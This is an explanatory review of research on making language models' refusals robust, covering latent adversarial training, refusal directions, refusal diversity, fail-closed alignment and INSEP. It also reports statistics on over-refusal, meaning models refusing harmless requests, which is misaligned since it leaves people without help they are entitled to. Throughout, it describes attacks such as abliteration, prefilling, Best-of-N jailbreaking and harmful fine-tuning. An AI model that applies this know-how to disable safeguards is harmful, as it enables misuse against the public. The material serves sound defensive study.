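Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations, so it doesn't require anyone to write attack prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) learn 512 disturbances at once and try to make them cause different kinds of harmful behaviour. The training is supervised and doesn't involve RL.

Each disturbance is a direction added to the activations at an early layer. The researchers measure the average change it causes at a later layer, and collect these changes as the columns of a matrix C. They choose the disturbances that maximise the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is larger when the changes are large and point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

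To check whether this also makes the outputs more varied, Chen, Wang and colleagues generated an answer to the same request under each disturbance and calculated the semantic entropy of the answers. Both the entropy and the harmfulness of the answers rose as they optimised the disturbances. Different disturbances led to role-play, code, answers in other languages and direct compliance.

The resulting models were more robust than those from four earlier forms of latent adversarial training. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 29.4 across seven attacks before training, 8.7 after the best earlier method and 4.1 after the new one. It refused 5.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before training, 15.4% after that earlier method and 12.5% after the new one.

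The biggest improvement was on an attack that hides requests in code. The earlier methods left Qwen's score on this attack between 18.9 and 20.2, and the new method reduced it to 6.3. The results were similar on Llama and Mistral models. This fits the argument for variety, since some of the disturbances had made the model answer in code, which the earlier methods seldom did.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared training with no disturbance, one disturbance, the 64 least similar disturbances and all 512. The 64 worked as well as the 512, and both worked much better than a single disturbance. They call this causal evidence that coverage matters more than the number of disturbances. The result does show that most of the 512 were unnecessary. But none of the four settings used 64 similar or randomly chosen disturbances, so we can't tell whether choosing the least similar ones helped.

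### The defender's own answers

These measures of variety all describe the attacks or the harmful behaviour they cause, not how varied the trained defender's answers are. Even the semantic entropy in the latent adversarial training study comes from the perturbed model, whose behaviour the training is meant to correct.

Training may make the defender's answers less varied. When a request is harmful, MAGIC gives the defender 1 point for a harmless answer, then adds 0.5 if it refuses or subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. A refusal therefore earns 1.5 points, while a safe answer that offers some other kind of help earns 0.5. Self-RedTeam's rewards have the same structure. These rewards should lead the defender to replace other safe answers with refusals, although they don't favour any particular wording. The DPO researchers note that the refusals in safety data are already very alike, and that this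 might limit robustness.

The tests also couldn't detect the risk described in the tail argument, at least for the two self-play methods, because Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both ran their main safety tests at a temperature of 0. A defender that refused an attack only 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 could pass such a test, although ten samples at that temperature would include at least one harmful answer 99.4% of the time. Sampling many answers to each attack prompt would show whether training against varied attacks had removed the harmful answers or only made them less likely than a refusal.

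## Training a model to refuse in varied ways

Language models often refuse in almost the same words. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals were identical, although newer models give more varied refusals with reasons. More varied wording can't lower ρ by itself, but if a model learns only one way to refuse, an attacker may be able to disable all its refusals at once.

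### How attackers disable refusal

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. In many models, harmful prompts shift the activations in roughly the same direction, and refusal depends heavily on that shift. Someone with access to the model's weights can suppress this refusal direction while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). The model's refusal rate on harmful questions fell from 100% to 21%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 47.5% to 46.8%.

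Prompts alone can have a similar effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak prompt all weakened the activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. A version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training still gave harmful answers to 82% of prompts with scrambled word order. Restoring the refusal direction while the model was answering cut this rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Relying on a single refusal direction can therefore be a weakness even if the attacker never sees the weights.

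### Stable rank and the first words of a refusal

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the weak point to repetitive training data. Suppose SFT teaches a model to begin a refusal with the token r. The loss on that token pushes the model's final activations in the direction

w_r − Σ p(k) w_k

where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p(k) is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the first term is the same for every prompt, so the pushes mostly point the same way.

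Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, and the denominator is the part of that sum that lies along the direction with the largest share. Ten vectors of equal length have a stable rank of 1 if they all point the same way and 10 if they are all at right angles to one another.

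To apply this to refusals, Labunets represents each first token by its own vector, at right angles to the others. The stable rank of a set of refusals is then 1 divided by the share that start with the most common first token. If 60 out of 80 refusals start with the same token, the share is 0.75 and the stable rank is 1.33, even if the other 20 all start with different tokens. If 16 first tokens are equally common, the stable rank is 16. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset therefore raises the stable rank very little if most refusals still start the same way.

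Only some of this variety reaches the model's activations. In one test, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that began in 1 to 16 different ways, and calculated the training signal without updating the model. The signal's stable rank rose with the number of different starts, but soon levelled off in the last layer. The stable rank in the middle layer that Labunets used to find the refusal direction was about 2.3 times as high as in the last layer.

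Labunets also calculated how one small training step would move the activations on seven sets of prompts. Steps towards a refusal moved them along the existing refusal direction, and steps towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable rank of the refusal steps was only about 1 to 3, although each set had 60 prompts. The main axis of these steps only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in the middle layer. These results fit the explanation, but they come from a model that had already learned to refuse, so they can't show how the direction first formed.

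### Fine-tuning with more refusal starts

For a more direct test, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The model originally answered these questions, so refusing them was new behaviour. Labunets trained separate versions on refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings equally often. Labunets then took the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60% of the questions, suppressed the refusal direction and measured how many refusals disappeared.

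Versions with more varied starts had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. The paper shows most of these results only as plots, but it reports that the largest loss at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 starts and 37.5 with 16. If the test used the same 40 questions, the losses were 22 and 15 refusals. The difference is large enough to be interesting, but it would amount to seven questions, and Labunets doesn't report repeated runs.

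The losses were also largest during a short period of training and shrank afterwards, so the comparison of the 60% checkpoints shows the versions near their most vulnerable point. A developer who trained for longer might get some of the same protection without varying the refusals.

An earlier test without fine-tuning found a weaker effect. Labunets selected groups of 80 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset so that the dataset's refusals in each group began in between 1 and 16 different ways. Groups with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, but suppressing the refusal direction removed only slightly fewer refusals. Since the model was the same for every group, the differences must have come from the prompts. Prompts with more varied refusals may also cover more varied subjects, so this test can't show what would happen if a developer changed only the refusals.

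These experiments vary refusals across prompts, whereas output diversity is variation among a model's answers to the same prompt. A model could start every refusal about weapons with "No" and every refusal about malware with "Sorry", yet always give the same answer to any one prompt. Developers could therefore try to spread refusal over more directions without making the model less predictable on each prompt.

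The evidence is still narrow. It comes from one small model, English prompts and supervised training, and the fine-tuning test used harmless questions. The only attack suppressed a single direction, which Labunets estimated from the same prompts used to test it. Reusing the prompts favours the attacker, but Labunets did not test attacks that suppress several directions, an obvious way to attack a model that spreads refusal over more directions. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

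### The released OLMo checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its OLMo model after each stage of training: SFT, then DPO, then RL with rewards for answers that a program can check. Labunets tested the versions on 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench. All the versions from SFT onwards refused nearly every prompt, but suppressing the refusal direction removed substantially fewer refusals from the SFT version than from the later ones.

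This is only weak evidence that RL makes refusals easier to disable, because the larger loss appeared after DPO, before RL began, and the stages used different data, objectives and numbers of updates. The SFT version was more resistant than the later versions, but their stable ranks largely overlapped and their refusal directions were very similar. Something else must have caused the difference, which weakens the case for using stable rank to predict how vulnerable a model is.

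Labunets's derivation doesn't cover DPO or RL. If the same mechanism operates in RL, a reward that scores all refusals equally should preserve the variety that SFT created, while SIRL, which favors low-entropy refusals, would tend to remove it.

### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues changed refusals more drastically. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with long refusals that GPT-4o had written, along with 5,711 harmless examples. Each refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and gave an ethical reason. The table shows how often the models refused harmful questions:

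| Model | Original | Original, direction suppressed | Long refusals | Long refusals, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

This effect is much larger than the one in Labunets's experiment, and it fits the theory about first words, since a refusal that opens with an overview of email spoofing will start differently from one that opens with an overview of shoplifting. But these refusals were also longer and gave more explanation, which may have protected the models instead of the varied openings.

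The comparison also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the originals, so some of the protection could come simply from more safety training. Some could also come from damage to the models, since 11% of the Llama model's answers were incoherent after the attack and the judge may have counted them as refusals. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

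In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured over-refusal when they varied the form of refusals. They fine-tuned four base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. In one version, each safety answer had a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and in another it had only the explanation. Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 39% to 71%. The average rate of harmful answers on four jailbreak-style benchmarks hardly changed, at 20% compared with 21%. On plain requests from MaliciousInstruct, the rate rose from 2% to 6%.

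Stock refusals may teach a model to react to superficial cues, such as a violent-sounding verb in a question about balloons. Using 15 different phrasings of the refusal sentence also reduced over-refusal, but by less than leaving the sentence out. Varied wording may therefore be useful even if it gives little protection against jailbreaks.

### Many directions, one mechanism

A model can have several refusal directions and still be easy to attack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes or declining questions that lack essential information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any one direction increased refusals in much the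 same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

Suppressing a single safety direction also removed most refusals across safety categories. It left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on prompts that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as missing information. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. If training on varied refusals only added new styles around that core, an attacker could still disable all of them at once.

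### Building redundant refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong try to make the mechanisms independent. Their method, fail-closed alignment, trains the model in ten rounds. Each round identifies a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones disabled, so it can't keep using the same mechanism. A KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

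To see whether disabling all the earlier directions was necessary, Coalson and Hong trained another version of Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction disabled in each round. Both versions learned several directions that could cause refusals. When they removed all ten directions found during training, the ASR on harmful requests rose to only 1% with the full method but to 97% with the simpler version. This is strong evidence that having more directions isn't enough, and that each has to keep working when the others fail.

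They compared the method with four other defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to recover after a harmful beginning. CAT resembles latent adversarial training (LAT) but disturbs the prompt's representation before it enters the first layer, and DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse with one refusal direction disabled. The table shows averages across models, with only four of the five models in the middle column:

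| Defence | ASR, six jailbreak attacks | ASR, refusal direction suppressed | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 7.6% |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 12.1% | 41.2% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 5.5% | 53.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 40.4% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 20.4% |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest ASR, but its lead over LAT on the jailbreak attacks was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.051). It had a clearer advantage in avoiding over-refusal. Its models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts, averaged over XSTest and ordinary instructions, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences. However, its training data included 200 XSTest questions, which probably helped on the 50 XSTest questions used for testing. Over-refusal also varied between models. Llama-2-7B refused 54%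 of the XSTest questions after training, up from 28%.

Coalson and Hong also tested two models with repeated attempts, using the random prompt changes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. After 7,200 attempts per request, the defence had reduced ASR from 98% to 14% on Llama-2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. DeepRefusal did better on Gemma, with 8%. A persistent attacker could therefore still get harmful answers from the defended models, though they had given none when asked directly.

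The defence was much weaker when the attacker could write the first few words of the model's answer. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) in this setting from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time, compared with an average ASR of 0.5% against the six jailbreak attacks. Varied refusal openings would have a similar limitation, because an attacker who writes the start of the answer can bypass all of them.

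Fail-closed alignment doesn't depend on varied wording. Its training examples are the original model's refusals, and Coalson and Hong observe that the trained model's refusals stay closer to the original's than those produced by the other defences. Replacing these examples with text from another model made the defence less effective. A model can therefore have redundant mechanisms that trigger refusal even if the wording of its refusals changes little. Coalson and Hong tested only models that don't reason before answering, and acknowledge that reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms.

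### Attackers who hold the weights

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts look more alike along the refusal direction, without varying the wording of its refusals. This similarity makes the direction harder for an attacker to identify. The model also trains on its original refusals so that it keeps the ability to refuse.

They compared this method with six published defences on eight models. On one of these, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, a combined score for safety, answer quality and retained knowledge rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The comparison did not include long refusals or fail-closed alignment. According to Brugere and colleagues, researchers had tested each earlier defence designed for this threat against at most one attack of this kind, and had not compared long refusals with any other defence.

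On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT reduced the average harm score to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model refused 86% of harmless prompts. On six of the eight models, another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time that defence had damaged the model's answers or made the model refuse too often.

None of the seven defences gave much protection against an attacker who fine-tuned the model on harmful examples. After 100 training steps, the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B had harm scores from 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model. Spreading refusal over more directions might not stop such an attacker either, because fine-tuning can change all of them at once.
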